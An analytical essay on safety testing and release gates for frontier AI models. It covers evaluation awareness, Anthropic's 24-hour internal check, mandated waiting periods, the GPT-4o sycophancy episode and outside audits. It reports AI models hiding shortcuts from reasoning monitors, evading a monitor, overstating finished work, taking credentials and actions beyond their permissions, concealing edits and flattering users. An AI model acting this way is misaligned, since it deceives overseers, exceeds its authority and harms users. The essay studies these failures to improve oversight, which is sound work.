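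A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task. In 26.8% of runs designed to detect scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims), GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested for alignment. The figure was 1.2% in tests for cheating on tasks and 0.018% in real conversations. The researchers also judged that such thoughts were more likely to affect the model's decisions in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

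Replayed conversations therefore seem much harder to recognise as tests. But this experiment replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, which is an easy case. When a developer tests a new model, the earlier replies come from an older one, and the new model might detect the difference.

Anthropic's published summaries are less precise for newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put this awareness into words. A company that searches only the written reasoning for mentions of tests will therefore underestimate how often the model is aware of being tested. The model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in real use. When researchers suppressed the internal signals of that awareness, the model communicated differently in coding tasks.

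Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The model also appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, though the company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. But that model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

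A clean result on an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence than the same result in a realistic setting, but none of this proves that current models pass safety tests by pretending.

### Checks that leak into training

A screen can also lose accuracy if developers train a model against the signal the screen relies on. Many checks for deception use the model's written reasoning, which may reveal a shortcut that the final answer doesn't. If training penalizes the model for mentioning shortcuts, the model may learn to stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

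Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that, during one training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the mentions would have thought the model was improving.

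This was a single training run, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cited the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer might make the same mistake less directly, for instance by repeatedly choosing the snapshot that does best on a reasoning monitor.

Checks that use only the model's actions and answers would be less exposed to this failure. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning from their grader raised the average forecasting error for misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts, the error roughly tripled. Access to the reasoning therefore matters most for kinds of dishonesty that are hard to detect from the answer alone.

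### Which screens have a track record

Replaying chats is the best-validated cheap test, because OpenAI has compared the resulting forecasts with real use over several releases. The evidence supports using it to look for large changes in common misbehaviour in ordinary chat, but not yet to approve a new agent or rule out rare, catastrophic behaviour.

There is much less evidence on how well biology benchmarks predict the results of costly tests. The laboratory trial suggests that the benchmarks can raise false alarms about how much a model helps novices, but nobody has used such trials to compare weak models with strong ones and measure how often a low-scoring model is actually dangerous. The policies that excuse low-scoring models from costly tests depend on that figure. Until researchers measure it, the case for skipping those tests is strongest for models that score far below both experts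 and models already known to be capable, and weakest for a new flagship model whose scores merely resemble its predecessor's.

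## Checks before a new model is used inside its own company

Most of the costly tests that a developer might skip are due before public release, but its staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. A frontier model can work as an agent that writes and runs code on internal systems, sometimes with little supervision. In its risk analysis for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered a model that uses such access to tamper with its developer's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. A model could do this even if the company never released it.

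Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company published its safety assessment in a system card on April 7. Some outside pilot users also had early versions. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company's launch partners got the model well before April 7, so Anthropic should have published its risk analysis sooner.

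Some models are used inside a company but never released, and a company that tests models only before release would never have to test them. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), staff were using it heavily, including to write software and automate engineering work.

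Internal models may also have weaker protections. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". But a company can monitor its own staff's use more closely than the public's, and can withdraw a model quickly if something goes wrong.

### The 24-hour check on Mythos Preview

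Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could therefore use early snapshots immediately in coding tools that let a model act with little human approval.

Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic added a 24-hour gate, during which the company kept the first usable version out of its agentic tools and gave access only to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. They put the model through simulated situations, sometimes while suppressing its internal signals that it was being tested. They also checked whether it was hiding dangerous abilities or could evade monitoring, and replayed a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents. Security specialists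 tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own. It refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But there were some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. The team recommended going ahead, and after research leaders reviewed the recommendation, Anthropic let its staff use the model as an agent.

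### What the check missed

Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. A researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down every similar evaluation that anyone was running, despite warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. Early versions also searched the computer's memory for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had withheld, and one kept its unauthorized edits out of a file's change history.

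Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal, and it thinks the risk was manageable, so the decision to allow internal use may have been right. But Anthropic admitted that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it made that decision. The most concerning behaviours "were not caught by this window" and emerged only when the company monitored internal use.

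Anthropic gave several explanations for why its testers missed the worst behaviour. Its automated auditor has trouble imitating the very long working sessions in which that behaviour occurred. The behaviour is also rare, so testers would need many transcripts to see it. Because only a small group had access, the model did a narrower range of work than it later did across the company. The testers also had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

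A longer check would solve only some of these problems. Testers could collect more transcripts and look for subtler faults, but the simulated sessions would be no more realistic, and a small group still couldn't use the model in as many ways as a whole company would.

Comparing the model with its predecessor would also have been misleading. In tests of what the model was inclined to do, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared to pose less risk than Claude Opus 4.6, so a rule that clears any model that behaves at least as well as the last one would have cleared Mythos Preview. The extra danger came from its greater ability, and from staff who gave it harder work with less supervision because it was so reliable.

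Anthropic plans to rehearse the check on an even earlier snapshot to fix faulty tests before the 24 hours begin. It also plans to run more tests inside its real agentic tools, and said it would repeat the check for future models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its "pre-internal-deployment review process", so the check seems to have become a regular step.

Anthropic kept monitoring the model after it passed the 24-hour check, which is how the company found the problems. It then changed the training several times and saw no similarly severe misbehaviour in the final version. If the company had stopped monitoring after the pass, it might have given partners an early version without knowing about the problems.

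### Fixed waiting periods

Some proposals would make companies wait a minimum time before using a new model internally. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a limited version. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might get longer. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has also paused general releases and delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

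The main purpose of the wait is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If each new model starts work on its successor immediately, dangerous abilities could arrive before testers are ready for them.

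Amodei also wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer for models with "significantly greater capabilities". His proposal, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let a government agency extend the period substantially. A separate part of the plan would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.

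Anthropic's 14-day wait is narrower than its 24-hour check, which kept Mythos Preview out of agentic tools altogether. The wait rules out only one kind of research, so a new model could still run as an agent on company systems for other work during those 14 days. The wait therefore offers little protection against leaks, deleted work or tampering unless Anthropic also restricts the model in other ways.

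### Starting the wait with a fingerprint

It can be hard to say when a waiting period begins, because developers keep training a model after the first usable snapshot. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that the company send an outside auditor a hash of each snapshot it may want to use. A hash is a short string calculated from the model's exact weights. The hash changes if the weights change, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it.

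The company could use that snapshot only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. Wang suggests starting with 10 days and possibly increasing the wait to 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named snapshot to deal with a specific incident.

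Wang chose to let training continue during the wait because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer snapshots for testing. If a company submits a snapshot every week and the wait is 10 days, then once the first snapshot clears, staff always have a version that is between 10 and 17 days old. They work with a slightly older model than the company's newest, but they never have to stop work.

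Filing a hash would prevent a company from testing one version and deploying another, provided the auditor could check which version was running. But a repair would restart the wait. If testers find a moderate fault on day nine of a 10-day wait, the company can fix it and wait another 10 days, or deploy the faulty version the next day. A rule requiring the company to fix certain faults before use would prevent it from deploying a version with those faults.

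Others have proposed stricter limits. Wang cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that only models trained at least nine months earlier should assist with AI research. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, would let companies use only publicly released models for that research, partly so that outsiders could see what the most capable models can do. Brinton's rule would give a company a strong reason to release a model early, even if the model was more dangerous in public hands than inside the company. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks, and under this rule the company could not have used the model for AI research.

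### How much a wait would slow AI progress

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long these waits would delay superintelligence. It uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research might speed up as AI does more of the work. Lifland, who works on that model, published estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Wait before research use | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automatable (Lifland) |
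|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 126 days | – | – |
| 60 to 90 days | – | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. In a 60-day wait, they lose 10 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, they lose 7 days in the shorter wait and 30 in the longer one. A wait therefore slows a company most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when testers most need the time. The totals in the table are larger because the company would have to wait again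 for later models.

The estimates from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock agree fairly well, but they come from the same underlying model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly better models, so it would probably have less effect. Lifland also stresses that the figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

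The forecasts are sensitive to assumptions about how well AI can do research. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum writer ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether an experimental result will matter in real use. This moved the predicted date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is several times larger than the estimated delay from any wait in the table. The estimated delays also depend on how much each new model speeds up research, though the shift doesn't mean they are wrong by 20 months.

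In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical abilities arrived could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not gain that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait much more harshly and imagines a takeoff lasting six more generations of models. Six waits would delay it by at most 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one. Lifland also wants a longer wait but thinks the 14-day version is useful practice.

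Anthropic has separately delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the company can still prepare better training methods.

### Time for slower tests

A wait seems easier to justify if its purpose is to allow time for tests. In the earlier example, where three tests take 2, 5 and 20 days, a 14-day wait is long enough for the first two but not the third. A 60-day wait is long enough to run all three in sequence, with 33 days left for repairs and repeat tests. METR's 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 would just fit into 14 calendar days if METR got access at the start.

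A fixed wait also makes skipping tests less tempting. If a company has to wait anyway, skipping a full evaluation saves only money and staff time. Managers have less reason to press testers for an early answer, as long as the tests can finish within the waiting period.

If the tests take longer, a fixed waiting period can have the opposite effect, because staff may plan their work around day 15 or day 61 and treat an unfinished test as an obstacle. Wang mentions that the wait could instead last until the company meets some condition. Requiring both a minimum number of days and the completion of named tests would deal with both problems, but the company would have to decide in advance which tests mattered.

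The harm from waiting depends on what the rule forbids. Under Anthropic's version, safety researchers can use a new model immediately. Wang's version allows only safety testing, so it would delay their work too. That delay is a loss if the new model is much better at finding flaws in software or other models, but a broader exception for safety work would be easier to abuse.

### Evasion and waiting without testing

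A company under pressure could avoid a wait by relabeling the model or the work. It could decide that a new model does not "advance the frontier", or describe a project as safety research or routine engineering when the results will also improve the next model. The same agent might clean up training data for a safety team and a capabilities team on the same day.

Anthropic's wording is also ambiguous about timing. The 14 days begin "after training", but Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview before training ended. Wang's rule is clearer because each snapshot has its own filing date. It also covers a whole family of models as soon as any snapshot is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements can't add up unnoticed. Companies would still make the first judgment about whether a model was covered. Wang proposes a penalty for getting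 it wrong but doesn't specify its size.

Even a company that follows the rule honestly may not have good tests to run. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. If the tests can't reveal a problem, a 60-day wait may only delay its discovery until staff start using the model.

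This is a serious concern because Anthropic learned about Mythos Preview's worst behaviour from real use. A company could spend part of the wait giving the model long, realistic tasks on sealed-off copies of its own systems. Anthropic has moved in this direction, and its automated auditor can now run coding sessions that include copies of Anthropic's real code. After the wait, a company could give the model to more staff in stages, with limited permissions at first.

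Testing can also do harm if the containment fails. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search and identified it only after finding more transcripts in August. A ban on internal use would not have prevented these break-ins, because Wang's rule and Anthropic's both allow safety tests during the wait. A company also has to check that the test environment is sealed before it puts a new model inside.

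## Checks before and after public release

The checks just before public release are a developer's last chance to keep a faulty model away from outsiders. They come when a delay is most awkward, because the company may have promised customers a date and competitors may be about to launch. After the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, a team recommended that the company go ahead. A final check can also leave a few experienced people with doubts even though nearly all the evidence is good.

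### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced that situation in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users used. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week.

A second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that the update went through.

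| Check | What it looked at | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Whether the model responds as the company wants | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | No failure reported |
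| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not part of the release process. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

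The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks made the model more agreeable. The trial results were then based partly on the same kind of rating. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter them, and the flattery then raises its ratings in the trial. Adding more users to the trial would not have fixed this.

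OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. But the company initially thought that together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Good results for individual changes were therefore weak evidence about the combined model.

The only remaining check was the expert testers, who did not name sycophancy as the problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based on their impressions alone. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

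OpenAI's sequencing error was to let good results from cheaper tests overrule its expert check, which it had rightly run before the decision. Such a mistake is much more tempting when the expensive check produces a feeling and the cheaper tests produce numbers, even though it seemed earlier like one no sensible company would make.

The testers' doubts also didn't prompt the company to run further tests. It considered them only when deciding whether to release or withhold the update. An expert's warning that is too vague to justify cancelling an update is still a good reason to investigate further. A team could have spent a few days writing prompts that invite flattery and comparing the new version's answers with the old one's.

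Hindsight makes it easy to judge OpenAI too harshly. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, and it did not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers usually feel that something is slightly off, their warnings have low specificity, and stopping for every one would delay many harmless updates.

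OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it had clearly identified the problem through monitoring. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although OpenAI could not take back the advice the model had already given, it could withdraw the model, so the episode lasted less than a week.

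Before the update, OpenAI had used tests for faults such as deception and made-up facts mostly to track progress. Afterward, it promised to treat those faults, and personality problems, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

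This removes the rule that numbers take precedence over judgment, but someone at the company still has to decide how strong a doubt must be to affect the launch. The promise would be firmer if a tester's objection automatically triggered a named test and the launch waited for the result.

OpenAI reserves red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. It concluded afterwards that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". CrowdStrike made a similar mistake with its small configuration file. Both companies examined a change less closely partly because they expected it to be minor.

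### Less time for the last tests

A company can weaken a late check by leaving too little time for it. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024), in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test*, reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests of the original GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May 2024 launch date. One of their sources said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

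In April 2025, Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, in the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

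Both reports rely heavily on anonymous sources, who may have been among the unhappiest people at the company. OpenAI's reply is partly reasonable, because a benchmark that takes an hour can be as informative as one that used to take a week. But automation helps much less when experts test a model by exploring it until they find something unexpected.

Outside evaluators have been working to similar timetables. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, about a quarter of the two months that the GPT-4 tester described, and other outside testers have also complained of short access. The comparison is rough because testers now have better tools and more experience, but it suggests that a clean result from a two-week review is weak evidence against dangers that take much longer to find.

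Managers may also fail to act on information they have. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI again discounted its staff's doubts after promising in 2025 to take them more seriously. That promise concerned how models behave at launch, however, and these warnings may have come through a different process.

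### The release that Anthropic held back

By late 2026, developers were more willing to delay. In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving some models to selected partners first, slowing some releases, and pausing some training and releases. Another gate applied to staff time instead of to a model. The article described about 150 product engineers moving to security, reliability and privacy work, with each reassigned team having to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

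OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI said at the time that it would eventually release the model, and did so the following month. The gate affected the release date and the safeguards, but the release itself was never in much doubt.

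In November, Anthropic went further and held back new frontier models from general release with no fixed end date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had paused these releases, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

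This is the clearest public example of a late gate stopping a product. The hold ends only when a condition is met, however long that takes. It also came after Anthropic had done most of the expensive work, when the experiments on failing products suggest that managers would continue. Perhaps stopping was easier because the fault lay in the filters, so managers could say that the model was good and the launch was late without admitting that the project had failed.

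Press reports tended to conflate the hold on general release with Anthropic's limits on internal use of one model and its delay in training the next. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei described the training delay as proactive, not a response to an incident, and said it could continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The hold on general release, by contrast, followed from a specific finding about the filters.

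Anthropic is reassigning staff to support these measures. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose about 7% at the opening after the announcement. This doesn't show why investors were buying, especially since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption were also circulating, but it is some evidence against the view that a public company can't announce a delay without alarming investors.

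A hold on general release protects only the general public. Selected partners could in principle still get a model early, and staff can use it under whatever limits Anthropic sets, as they already do with models it does not plan to release. Anthropic also sets the standard its filters must meet and decides whether they have met it.

### Government checks

The US government can formally examine some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a 30-day review period in which national security agencies can get early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

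An earlier draft proposed 90 days. PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. Fortune (2026) suggests that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive business. Thirty days may be enough for one round of tests, but 90 would have left more time to fix a serious fault and test again.

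That same month, US officials also ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, days after its launch. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), the company said it understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that used the technique to find a few minor software flaws. It said the flaws were already known and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, remained available to its vetted users.

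If Anthropic's own account is accurate, this looks like a false alarm, because the technique added little to what attackers could already do. But the demonstration may not have shown everything the technique could do. Either way, the government intervened most forcefully after launch, when the people it meant to protect had already been exposed for several days. If officials had found the bypass during a review before release, Anthropic could have examined it without withdrawing a product from its customers.

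### Audits after the decision

Some of the most thorough outside work happens after the release decision. On October 20, 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, and METR's best guess was that this was correct.

METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic also showed METR examples that it left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

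A safety argument based on models' limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. METR published its conclusion about models from July roughly three months later, when Anthropic could already have been using or preparing stronger ones. The review could influence what the company did next, but it came too late to affect the releases it covered. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with postponed trials of medicines that are already on sale.

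Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company over a longer period, could reduce that delay. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Johnson reports that Anthropic has also embedded SecureBio and Accenture. Embedded evaluators don't have to wait for a finished model and then fit their work into 10 business days. They can examine early versions, learn how the company's tools work, and see evidence that would never appear in a public report.

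Outside evaluators' main power is to publish. Anthropic can't veto the METR team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four embedded assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. If a delay pushes a warning past the launch, customers and regulators can't use it to object beforehand.

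Anthropic compared its arrangement to resident bank examiners. METR's access resembles an examiner's more than its authority does, because bank examiners report to a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only tell the company, and then the public, what it found. Publicity can still be effective if a company expects to lose customers, staff or political support over a bad report. It works less well when the evaluators are unsure, as METR was in October, because the company can quote the reassuring parts of a mixed verdict.

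METR also works inside both companies. That lets it compare them, but anything its methods miss could go unnoticed at two of the leading developers at once. Using several assessors with different methods, as OpenAI is doing, gives some protection against this.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, six companies agreed to make outside audits part of their normal controls. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. (As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

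1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that it will break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

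The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it allows for the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

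The auditors may therefore start a month before the companies have to settle the standards for the controls being audited. That could be useful if the auditors expose weak standards while the companies are still writing them. It could also mean that the first audits only check whether each company has followed its own rules.

The fourth layer comes closest to a power to stop a release. A board can overrule the chief executive, and a committee that must make sure problems are fixed could insist on fixing them before launch. But as Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers requires a release to wait for the auditor's findings. A company could release a model, receive a critical audit two months later, and correct the faults in the next version without breaking its promise.

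| Outside check | When it takes place | What the reviewers can do | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government review | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | Examine the model | No |
| METR's review of the Risk Report | Months after the report's cut-off date | Publish a verdict | No |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Continuously | Publish, subject to narrow redactions | No |
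| Assessors inside OpenAI | During an agreed project | Publish, subject to redactions and requested delays | No |
| Auditor under the accord | No fixed date | Report to a board committee | No, but the committee might |

Amodei wants the law to go further. According to Johnson, he suggested that Congress could empower a federal centre for AI standards to decide when a pause in training or deployment is warranted. An outside body could then stop a developer before release, but it would need reliable evidence early enough to act. The embedded evaluators are probably best placed to supply that evidence.

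### Gates that worked quietly

These cases are a poor sample of how release checks usually perform. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after it had reached the public. The reports about compressed testing came from people worried enough to speak to journalists. Anthropic disclosed its hold in an essay arguing for new laws, where an example of its own restraint was useful.

Routine successes are much less visible than failures. If a red team finds a fault and engineers fix it within days, the company has little reason to announce it, and the launch may not be late. Suppose expert testers object to five of a company's updates in a year. The company correctly holds back four but releases the fifth, which turns out to be harmful. Outsiders see only the harmful release and conclude that the company ignores its experts, although it listened to them the other four times.

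The public record can also make safety gates look better than they are. A check may miss a fault that nobody traces back to the model, or a company may overrule a tester without visible harm, and neither case appears in the record. The public therefore can't tell whether a company with no scandals has good gates or has been lucky.

Developers could correct much of this by publishing a simple log for each gate, showing how many models and updates reached it, how many it delayed or changed, how often managers overruled an objection, and what happened afterwards. OpenAI could then show whether its testers are usually right when they say a model seems "slightly off", and how much delay it should accept when they do.

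## Designing the first screen for a frontier model

A developer with a log like that could base its screen on its own past results. Most developers won't have one at first, so they will have to combine published evidence, arithmetic and judgement. Before choosing any tests, they need to decide what passing the screen will allow.

### What a pass may do

Passing the first screen could clear the model, shorten the later tests, or only decide which of them run first. A test can be good enough for one of these jobs and far too weak for another. In *Targeted test evaluation*, Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) argue that medical researchers should work out the minimum sensitivity and specificity for a test's intended job before they collect any data. They give the example of a screen with a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of only 0.30. Such a screen can still be useful, because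 it spares 30% of healthy people further testing and misses only one sick person in 1,000.

The right job for the first screen also depends on whether capacity for the full evaluation is limited. *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained* (Bouttell and Hawkins, 2021) models two quick covid tests that decide who gets a slower laboratory test, when 5% of people are infected. The first test misses half of infections but rarely flags a healthy person. If laboratories have room for everyone, it cuts laboratory tests by 94%. The second detects 96% of infections but flags half of healthy people, so it cuts laboratory tests by only 48%. But if laboratories are full, the first test is better because the people it flags are much more likely to be infected. The same number of laboratory tests then finds nearly eight times as many infections as it would without a screen.

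A government institute with many models to examine and few evaluators is like the laboratory at full capacity. It can reasonably clear a model that passes the first screen, because otherwise it would have to leave out models at random. A developer with one flagship model can nearly always find room for one full evaluation, so passing the screen should at most shorten that evaluation. This recommendation is a judgement, but we can calculate its cost.

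### When skipping the full evaluation pays

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous. A screen costs 1 unit and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The full evaluation costs 50 units and has a sensitivity of 0.95. The two tests err independently. These figures are invented, and a company would have to replace them with its own.

Out of 10,000 models, 500 are dangerous. The screen flags 450 of those and 2,850 safe ones, so 33% of models go on to the full evaluation. The average cost per model is 1 + 0.33 × 50 = 17.5 units, instead of 50. The full evaluation alone would miss 25 dangerous models. With the screen in front, the company misses 72.5 on average, which includes the 50 that the screen clears and 5% of the 450 that it flags. Misses rise from 0.25% of all models to 0.725%.

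The company saves 32.5 units per model but accepts an extra 0.475% chance of a miss. Skipping is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than 32.5 ÷ 0.00475, or about 6,800 units.

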